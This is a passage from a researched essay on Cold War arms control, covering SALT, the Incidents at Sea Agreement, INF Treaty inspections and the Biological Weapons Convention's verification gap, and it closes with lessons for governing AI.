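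The treaty set special rules for large radars because they take years to build, and a country that already had them could quickly add interceptors and defend its whole territory. It required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. There it could warn of an attack but would be poorly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

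The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons froze missile launchers for five years at the number each side already had or was building. Either side could raise its submarine force to the higher figure in the table only by scrapping older launchers. The totals are from NATO (1973).

| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, initial level | 656 | 740 |
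| On submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Total ceiling | 1,710 | 2,359 |

The unequal ceilings were hard to defend in Washington. An official who handled relations with Congress warned that voters would ask why the United States had no building programme of its own if it needed one. The ceilings were less lopsided than they looked, because they did not cover long-range bombers or warheads. The United States had many more of these bombers than the Soviet Union and was also ahead in warheads.

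Under both agreements, each side was to check the other's compliance by national technical means, such as satellites, rather than by inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellites had been photographing both countries for a decade, and the two governments now gave them legal protection. The negotiators could limit only what each side could verify this way. Silos and submarines are visible from orbit, so the agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers.

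The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private to discuss suspected violations and ambiguous activities. The commission had no power to punish anyone, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, but it let each government ask about a strange new building before accusing its rival in public. In the 1980s, it failed to resolve a dispute over a Soviet radar in Siberia. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the treaty therefore overstates the commission's record for that decade when it claims that every Soviet activity the United States questioned there either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation.

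### The race in warheads

In 1968 the United States began testing missiles that carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Each missile releases several warheads, which fly to separate targets. MIRVs allowed a country to multiply its striking power without building new launchers.

In 1969, well before the United States signed the agreement, its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, argued for a ban on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep MIRVs unrestricted. They could not afford a race in missile numbers during the Vietnam war and hoped that better technology would restore an American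 lead. After the signing, Kissinger told senators that the US lead in warheads would last for the agreement's whole term even if the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs.

In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed limits on MIRVs that the other was bound to refuse. The United States proposed to ban tests and deployment, but required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested a MIRV, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, so that it could catch up. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), argues that verification was a pretext. An official American advisory committee had concluded that the two countries could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors.

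Norris and Cochran's *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* estimates the two countries' forces year by year, including their land-based and submarine-based missiles during the freeze.

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
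| 1978 | 1,710 | 7,264 | 2,400 | 4,948 |

The United States added no launchers in these nine years, but its missile warheads more than quadrupled. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, and in the six years after the agreement its launchers increased by 17 percent and its warheads by nearly 150 percent. The American estimates of Soviet forces are uncertain, and the Pentagon published lower totals for both countries, but its figures show the same trend.

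Putting more warheads on each missile also made a surprise attack look more rewarding. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be sure of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 500. If every missile carries ten, it can destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and keep 800. In general, the attacker destroys more missiles than it uses if each missile carries more than two warheads. Schelling had wanted arms control to reduce the fear of such an attack.

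The calculation exaggerates the danger because it assumes perfect missiles and ignores the submarines and bombers that would survive to retaliate. Podvig (2008) argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that Soviet missiles never threatened American silos as seriously as Washington believed. That belief nevertheless helped to justify the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

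In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon rejects this excuse because everyone involved had known what would follow. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, and a harmful one, but doubted that Nixon could have both forced a ban on the Pentagon and persuaded Moscow to accept it. Hyland's doubt is reasonable, since the Soviet offer of 1970 would have let Soviet engineers finish testing, but Nixon hardly tried to get a ban.

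The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement left both sides free to enlarge their forces. Any limit on whatever is easiest to count has this weakness. A ceiling on the number of AI chips, for instance, would restrain developers less each year if they kept learning to do more with each chip.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

At the same summit, the two navies signed an agreement that restricted no weapons. American and Soviet warships had followed each other closely through the 1960s, and both sides had cut across bows, pointed guns and flown aircraft low over decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

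The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement requires captains to keep well clear of ships in formation and to signal their intentions. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or dazzle the crew on the bridge with searchlights. Pilots must take care when approaching ships and may not perform stunts over them. The Federation of American Scientists says each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and reports incidents to the other through naval attachés. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

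Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), officers from the two navies meet once a year to review incidents. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was monitoring a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) records that after two more incidents the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. The arrangement survived both that crisis and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The US Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) reports that American and Russian officers held the annual meeting in Washington in July 2019.

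The Incidents at Sea agreement lasted partly because the navies ran it themselves. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, out of the political limelight. A naval attaché can pass on a complaint without a summit or a statement from either country's leader. The rules also need no inspectors, because the crew of the other ship sees any violation as it happens. In a repeated game like this, neither navy gains much from cheating, because the other captain can respond in kind and both navies could lose crew in a collision.

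The agreement could not settle disputes about where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The agreement covers only the seas beyond territorial waters.

### Afghanistan and the treaty nobody ratified

Negotiations on a second agreement, SALT II, began in November 1972. Two years later President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings for both countries, including one of 1,320 on missiles with multiple warheads. That ceiling was well above the 1,046 such missiles the United States had planned, 550 on land and 496 on submarines.

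President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, at what *SALT Treaties* describes as their only summit. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. It also dealt with part of the problem the Interim Agreement had ignored, by limiting how many launchers could hold MIRVed missiles and how many warheads each type of missile could carry, with a maximum of ten on any land-based missile.

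In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and in January Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty. Ratification was already in doubt, and the Senate never took the treaty up again. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it as fatally flawed, became president in 1981.

Yet the limits held for several more years. Reagan said in 1982 that the United States would do nothing to undercut the unratified treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Schelling had described this kind of reciprocal restraint without a treaty in force, and it led both sides to retire weapons. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, record that the United States took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service in September 1985 to stay within the ceiling on MIRVed missiles, and that the Soviet Union retired old SS-11 missiles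 to make room for new SS-25s. American officials complained that the SS-25 broke the treaty's limit of one new type of land-based missile, and that Soviet engineers were encrypting test data that SALT II required them to leave readable. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of its ceilings by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

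Self-interest explains much of this restraint. The Soviet Union had missiles large enough to carry more than ten warheads and factories still producing them, so American commanders had reason to fear what it would deploy without a ceiling. Both sides also gave up little under the limits. Between 1979 and 1986, American strategic warheads rose from 10,800 to about 12,400, and Soviet ones from 6,700 to about 10,200. Kieninger cites intelligence projections of up to 14,000 Soviet warheads on land-based missiles alone by the mid-1980s, more than the Soviet Union ever had on all its strategic weapons. Poor forecasting may explain that gap as much as SALT II does.

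Arms talks resumed fairly quickly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American and Soviet officials held preliminary discussions on medium-range missiles in Geneva in October 1980, ten months after the invasion, and began formal negotiations in November 1981.

### The walkout of 1983

The medium-range talks concerned Europe. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in response, starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its medium-range missiles. Moscow refused to trade missiles it had already built for missiles the Americans had only planned. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise of their own during a walk in the woods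 near Geneva, but their governments rejected it.

On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament voted to accept the American missiles, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks. In December Soviet negotiators declined to set a date for the next round of the parallel talks on strategic weapons. For the first time since 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union were not negotiating limits on nuclear arms.

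In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add facsimile transmission to the 1963 hotline, and both more or less kept to the SALT II ceilings. Existing limits and work on a crisis channel therefore continued despite the break in talks on limits.

Moscow had said it would not return to the talks while the new missiles stayed in Europe, but in January 1985 it agreed to come back even though more were arriving. The boycott had failed to stop the deployment, and Reagan had just won a second term. In March 1983 he had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, some of them in space, which the Soviet government badly wanted to restrict. The new talks in Geneva covered space weapons as well as medium-range and strategic ones. They opened on 12 March 1985, nearly sixteen months after the walkout. Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader the day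 before, but his predecessor's government had already decided to return.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere.

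The case shows what satellites could and could not verify. They found the violation years before the radar could work, so the Soviet Union gained no military advantage from it. But photographs could not prove what the radar was for, and the Standing Consultative Commission argued over its purpose without reaching agreement. The Reagan administration declared the radar a violation in 1984, and critics of arms control made it their leading example of Soviet cheating. Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site to save money. They needed to close a gap in their warning system, and a legal site in the frozen far north-east would have cost much more.

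The United States stayed in the treaty but was also testing its limits. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would allow it to develop and test defences in space. Many of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty said this reading was wrong. Both governments evidently preferred a damaged treaty to none. Gorbachev let members of the US Congress visit the radar in 1987 and stopped its construction. In 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The dispute had lasted six years and ended only after the leadership in Moscow had changed.

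### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in outline to halve their strategic weapons and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The meeting broke down over missile defence because Gorbachev wanted the United States to confine its research to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

Before the talks failed, the two leaders had agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each on such missiles elsewhere. Gorbachev at first made this conditional on a deal on missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and by the summer both sides were ready to give up the whole class of missiles. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

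The INF Treaty banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* calls it the first superpower agreement to reduce nuclear arsenals and to eliminate an entire category of weapon. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. A total ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile of the wrong type would prove a violation. The treaty lasted until 2019.

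Its inspection rules went far beyond anything the Soviet Union had accepted in the test ban talks, when Khrushchev would not allow a fourth visit a year. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts five types of on-site inspection:

- Baseline inspections checked the numbers that each side had declared at the start.
- Elimination inspections allowed the other side to watch the missiles being destroyed.
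- Close-out inspections confirmed that a base or factory had stopped all banned activity.
- Quota inspections were short-notice visits to declared sites, 20 a year for the first three years, then 15 and later 10.
- Continuous monitoring stationed inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in each country for up to thirteen years.

The American monitors lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 and was now assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked alike in their canisters. In *When We Were Nuclear Inspectors*, published in The American Conservative, a former inspector describes measuring the canisters in railway wagons with a tape and, eight times a year, choosing one for the Soviet staff to open. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant at Magna, Utah. The United States carried out 452 inspections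 in addition to its permanent post at Votkinsk, according to a fact sheet from the American inspection agency, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

The inspectors could visit only the sites that the treaty listed, so finding a missile hidden elsewhere still depended on satellites and spies. The treaty also did not require either side to destroy its warheads. Each could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before it destroyed a missile. The treaty did not limit the strategic arsenals, which together held almost 24,000 warheads in 1987, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1989.

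### Arms control or political change

Jervis credited the breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years mainly to political change in the Soviet Union, and the INF Treaty supports his view. Its central bargain was one Reagan had offered in 1981 and Moscow had rejected outright. Satellites and sensors had not improved enough between 1981 and 1987 to explain the reversal. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and did not believe the West was about to attack, so he had less to fear from inspectors and could give up 1,000 more missiles than the Americans.

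Supporters of Reagan's policy credit the American missiles for the agreement, because NATO had nothing to trade for the SS-20s until it deployed them. The order of events fits this account, but the missiles had been in Europe for more than three years before Gorbachev accepted the offer. His predecessors had responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks and deploying more missiles of their own. The American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain, but it took a different leader to act on it.

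The agreements of the 1970s had a more modest effect. The preamble to the ABM Treaty says that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons, but Krepon observes that the race "didn't skip a beat" once the treaty was in force. Without the treaty, the race might have been faster still, since planners on both sides would have had a further reason to add warheads. By the mid-1980s the talks had also given Gorbachev's diplomats resources they could use at once, such as agreed definitions of weapons, a tradition of protecting satellites, and negotiators who knew each other's positions in detail. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 drew on all of these. It limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads and closed the gap that Smith had pointed out in 1969 by counting warheads as well as launchers.

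Negotiation did little to speed the last cuts. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced, without a treaty, that the United States would take all 450 of its Minuteman II missiles off alert. Crews had finished by the next day. Gorbachev announced cuts of his own eight days after Bush's announcement.

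## The ban on biological weapons and its lack of verification, 1969–2026

President Nixon had set a precedent for the cuts that Bush announced in 1991. On 25 November 1969, eight days after the SALT talks opened in Helsinki, he declared that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Within three years both countries had signed a treaty banning them. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale.

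### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Nixon's announcement followed a review of more than six months, the first in over fifteen years. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. They also had little military value because germs take days to disable an enemy, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying he would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Kissinger, also argued that biological weapons were cheap, so American research would mainly show poorer countries how to acquire a weapon of mass destruction.

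Nixon did not apply this reasoning to chemical weapons. The secret order behind his announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept them for deterrence and retaliation. He never expected to use the biological weapons he gave up, so his decision is poor evidence that a leader would renounce a technology he thought decisive.

The order also allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. This was reasonable, because designing a vaccine against a weapon requires knowing something about the weapon. But from outside, a rival would have trouble telling such research from preparation for an attack.

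### What the 1972 Convention bans

In 1969, Britain proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted it to cover chemical weapons too, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 parties, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, because an activity's purpose determines whether it is illegal. For example, a company may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but an army may not grow them to fill a bomb. The parties also give up equipment designed to deliver such germs or toxins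 in war.

The general-purpose criterion covers organisms that nobody had discovered or designed in 1972, whereas a list of banned germs would have gone out of date. The criterion's weakness is that an inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory still has to work out why it is there. Soviet researchers, for example, made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to several antibiotics, with the stated aim of letting doctors give the live vaccine and antibiotics together. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes this project and another, ostensibly about immunity, that produced a strain able to overcome the standard vaccine in animals.

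The Convention provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. The United States accepted this partly because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, so even an unreliable Soviet promise seemed better than none. Nixon assured the public that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

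### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme as Nixon closed the American one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) links the decision to expand to powerful new biotechnologies, including methods of combining DNA from different organisms. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. No treaty body could have shown them that the American programme had ended.

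Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 research institutes and factories in the Soviet programme. The institutes and factories worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two civilian ministries and Biopreparat, which was officially a pharmaceutical organisation. Satellites, which could count missile silos, could not show what was growing inside a factory. Most of what outsiders know concerns Biopreparat. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the Defence Ministry's part of the programme larger and more important, and says the open literature contains almost nothing about it. The Agriculture Ministry developed weapons against livestock and crops.

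In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. According to local accounts, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military plant, had left its air filters unable to stop spores, which drifted over the city. People fell ill up to 4 kilometres away, and animals as far as 50 kilometres away. Soviet reports listed 66 deaths among 96 cases, while witnesses reported about 105 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the true figure is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most hospital records.

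Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at the plant and asked for an explanation in 1980, but could not send anyone to look. Meselson found the Soviet account plausible in 1988, after Soviet doctors presented it in Washington.

Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. The team interviewed doctors, visited cemeteries and examined tissue that local pathologists had preserved, as Infection Control Today recounts. They then mapped where the victims had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.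 The map also let the team identify the day of the release, and Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the result was "definitive proof".

Sahl and colleagues later sequenced bacterial DNA from two victims and found an ordinary strain with no sign of genetic engineering. Their result fits an accident at a plant that mass-produced anthrax, though DNA alone could not show where the spores came from.

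The Soviet government had a strong motive to stay silent about Sverdlovsk, because an honest warning would have exposed a banned programme. Incident notification is least reliable when it would reveal a violation of this kind.

The best evidence of the programme's size came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments challenged Gorbachev in private. A public accusation might have weakened him and endangered the nuclear talks, which continued.

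### How the trilateral visits broke down

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites beforehand and evaded many questions during the visits. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to offensive work. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to the trilateral process, which would let each side visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow once the three governments had settled the rules.

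Western teams toured more Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain. One was an Indiana plant owned by the drug company Pfizer. The American government had built it during the Second World War to make biological weapons but never produced any there. The Russian visitors treated the old equipment as evidence of a continuing capability, and the episode left American drug companies wary of international inspection.

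The talks then stalled over the military sites. Western officials wanted to see the laboratories that Alibek and Pasechnik had been least able to describe. Russian officials insisted on equal access to Western military sites and on agreeing the rules first. Equal access seemed fair, but it let either side stop the process by rejecting the other's terms. The earlier visits had also raised more suspicions than they settled, because the three governments had never agreed on what would prove that a site was not being used for weapons work. By about 1996 the process had lapsed without a visit to any Russian military laboratory.

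Gorbachev had tried to end the programme, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) conclude in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that the US and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded. The programme's most important facilities were still closed to outsiders when the book was written, and Russia had made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

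### The protocol that Washington rejected

The Convention's parties began negotiating a verification protocol in Geneva in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Its main provisions fell between those of the Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Draft protocol of 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
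|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yearly, not legally binding | Compulsory for listed kinds of site | Compulsory |
| Routine visits | None | A limited number, to declared sites | Regular inspections |
| Visits on suspicion | None | On request, subject to a vote | On request, unless three-quarters of the governing council object |
| Permanent body | Small support unit | New organisation | Organisation with its own inspectors |

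On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch cheats, would give false confidence in countries that passed, and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. In December the US official John Bolton proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The meeting broke up, and the parties did not resume formal work on verification for two decades.

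Mahley's doubts about detection were well founded. A biological weapons laboratory can be small, and its staff can destroy a culture quickly and grow it again from a tiny sample. Even the UN inspectors in Iraq, who had far stronger powers than the protocol offered, needed four years after the 1991 Gulf War to get the government to admit producing biological weapons.

That case also supports the other side, because it shows that inspectors can sometimes catch a cheat by comparing records that do not agree, without finding a bomb. The inspectors had found that Iraq imported many tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not explain where the material had gone, and admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. The following month, the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, led to a fuller confession.

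An example with invented numbers shows how much a visit might be worth. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret programme. A visit would uncover such a programme 30 percent of the time, and would wrongly cast suspicion on an innocent country 2 percent of the time. After one clean visit, the chance that the rival is cheating is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.15.

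The visit has barely changed the estimated chance of guilt, and a government that treated it as proof of innocence would be making the mistake Mahley described. After ten clean visits, the same calculation puts the chance of guilt below 1 percent. But over ten visits, an innocent country would face an 18 percent chance of at least one false accusation. The visits would also be much less informative if the rival had moved its work to an undeclared site, since it would then pass every time.

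A government can therefore answer the false-assurance argument by reading weak evidence cautiously, without rejecting inspections. The objection about secrets is harder to answer. A drug company's production strains and methods may be worth billions of dollars, so the transparency–security trade-off applies to company secrets as well as state secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that the host could restrict access to sensitive rooms, but a host that was cheating could hide banned work in those rooms.

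American defence work had also become sensitive. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that Pentagon contractors had secretly built a small plant for growing microbes in Nevada, using equipment on open sale, to test whether a country could do so unnoticed. They grew only harmless organisms. The project supported Mahley's point about detection, but American officials would have been alarmed if another country had done the same.

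The lack of verification also makes accusations hard to settle. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had little evidence, but there was no standing body of inspectors to examine the laboratories and give an authoritative finding. The US State Department has reported in recent years that Russia maintains an offensive programme, but it has no way to make Russia open its laboratories.

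The declarations and visits required by the protocol would probably not have exposed a small, well-hidden laboratory. But they would have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to run, since dozens of institutes would have had to keep their cover stories consistent for years. The United States could reasonably have asked for a better text, but it ended the negotiation and proposed no other system of inspection.

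Inspections have worked better for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Armies need chemical weapons in bulk, which requires tonnes of ingredients and large stores that inspectors can count, and the American chemical industry helped design the rules. By July 2023, all the declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. However, Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013, and no government has ever requested an inspection because it suspected a violation.

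### Declarations and the working group of 2022

The Convention's only regular source of information is a yearly declaration, which the parties introduced in 1987 as a confidence-building measure. Governments report on their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and, since 1991, defence research and past weapons programmes, but nobody checks what they report. In the late 2010s only about 80 of more than 180 parties filed in a typical year, and the share did not pass half until the 2020s. Some governments lack the staff to complete the forms. Even if every party had filed, the declarations would not have exposed the Soviet programme, because its directors were lying about it.

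In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, and verification was one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a report. Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which ended after a day.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), an observer's daily account, reports that by the end of August 2026 the group's delegates had accepted 93.5 percent of the draft report, at least informally. That figure makes the negotiations look closer to success than they were, because every acceptance is provisional until the whole text passes and the remaining passages contain some of the oldest disputes. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries want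 to keep the right to refuse. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August the American delegation also questioned wording about legally binding verification.

The draft would create a scientific advisory body like the one that serves the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would also set up another working group to develop verification measures, so after four years of work, the best available result on verification is an agreement to keep negotiating. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

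The last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and that AI was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The parties are due to consider the group's work at a review conference in 2027.

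The Convention may have helped despite its weakness. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' own drawbacks, which had persuaded Nixon to renounce them before the treaty existed.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because Washington had resisted verification since 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the parties to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and to use the political opening. Responsible Statecraft suggested that the United States and Russia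 might cooperate on the subject despite the war in Ukraine.

Almost nothing followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a detailed account by a long-standing observer of the Convention's meetings, records that the White House and the State Department published no plan, and that the American delegation held a lunchtime event that December instead of submitting a paper to the working group. At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph but didn't connect it to AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would ensure that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

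Software of this kind could still help by comparing scientific papers, purchases and declarations across all countries at once, looking for contradictions like the one that exposed Iraq. It could not show what happens inside a closed laboratory, and governments have argued about access since the 1990s. They would also have to agree on who trained the system and what data it used, because a country that it flagged would have good reason to call it biased.

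### What carries over to AI

Biology and AI are most alike in being dual use. *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), observes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. The AI company Anthropic faced the same problem when it tried to judge whether people who asked its model Claude about dangerous biology meant harm. It looked at the subject of the research and at the user's country, institution and efforts to hide. In one case Claude answered because the research appeared to be about making a pathogen weaker. Under a treaty that banned AI models built for hostile purposes, inspectors would have to make such judgements about a rival state.

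Like work on biological weapons, AI work can leave few visible signs once a model exists, because copying the model or adapting it to a new task takes far less equipment than creating it. Private companies build the leading American models and guard their methods closely, so they may resist foreign inspectors for the same reasons that drug companies did. A government that negotiates AI inspections without involving these companies could repeat the mistakes of the 1990s.

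In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The 1972 Convention already forbids states from making such weapons by any method. A new ban would therefore add little unless it imposed duties that the Convention lacks, such as tests of what AI models can do or controls on who may use them.

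James Lewis doubts that governments would get even that far. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that the great powers do not yet have the shared sense of danger that Washington and Moscow had after the Cuban missile crisis, and that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States. He also thinks that AI makes biological weapons easier to design but no more attractive to use. That is probably right for most governments, though he overlooks Japan's germ attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War. Terrorists may also care less than governments do about infecting their own side.

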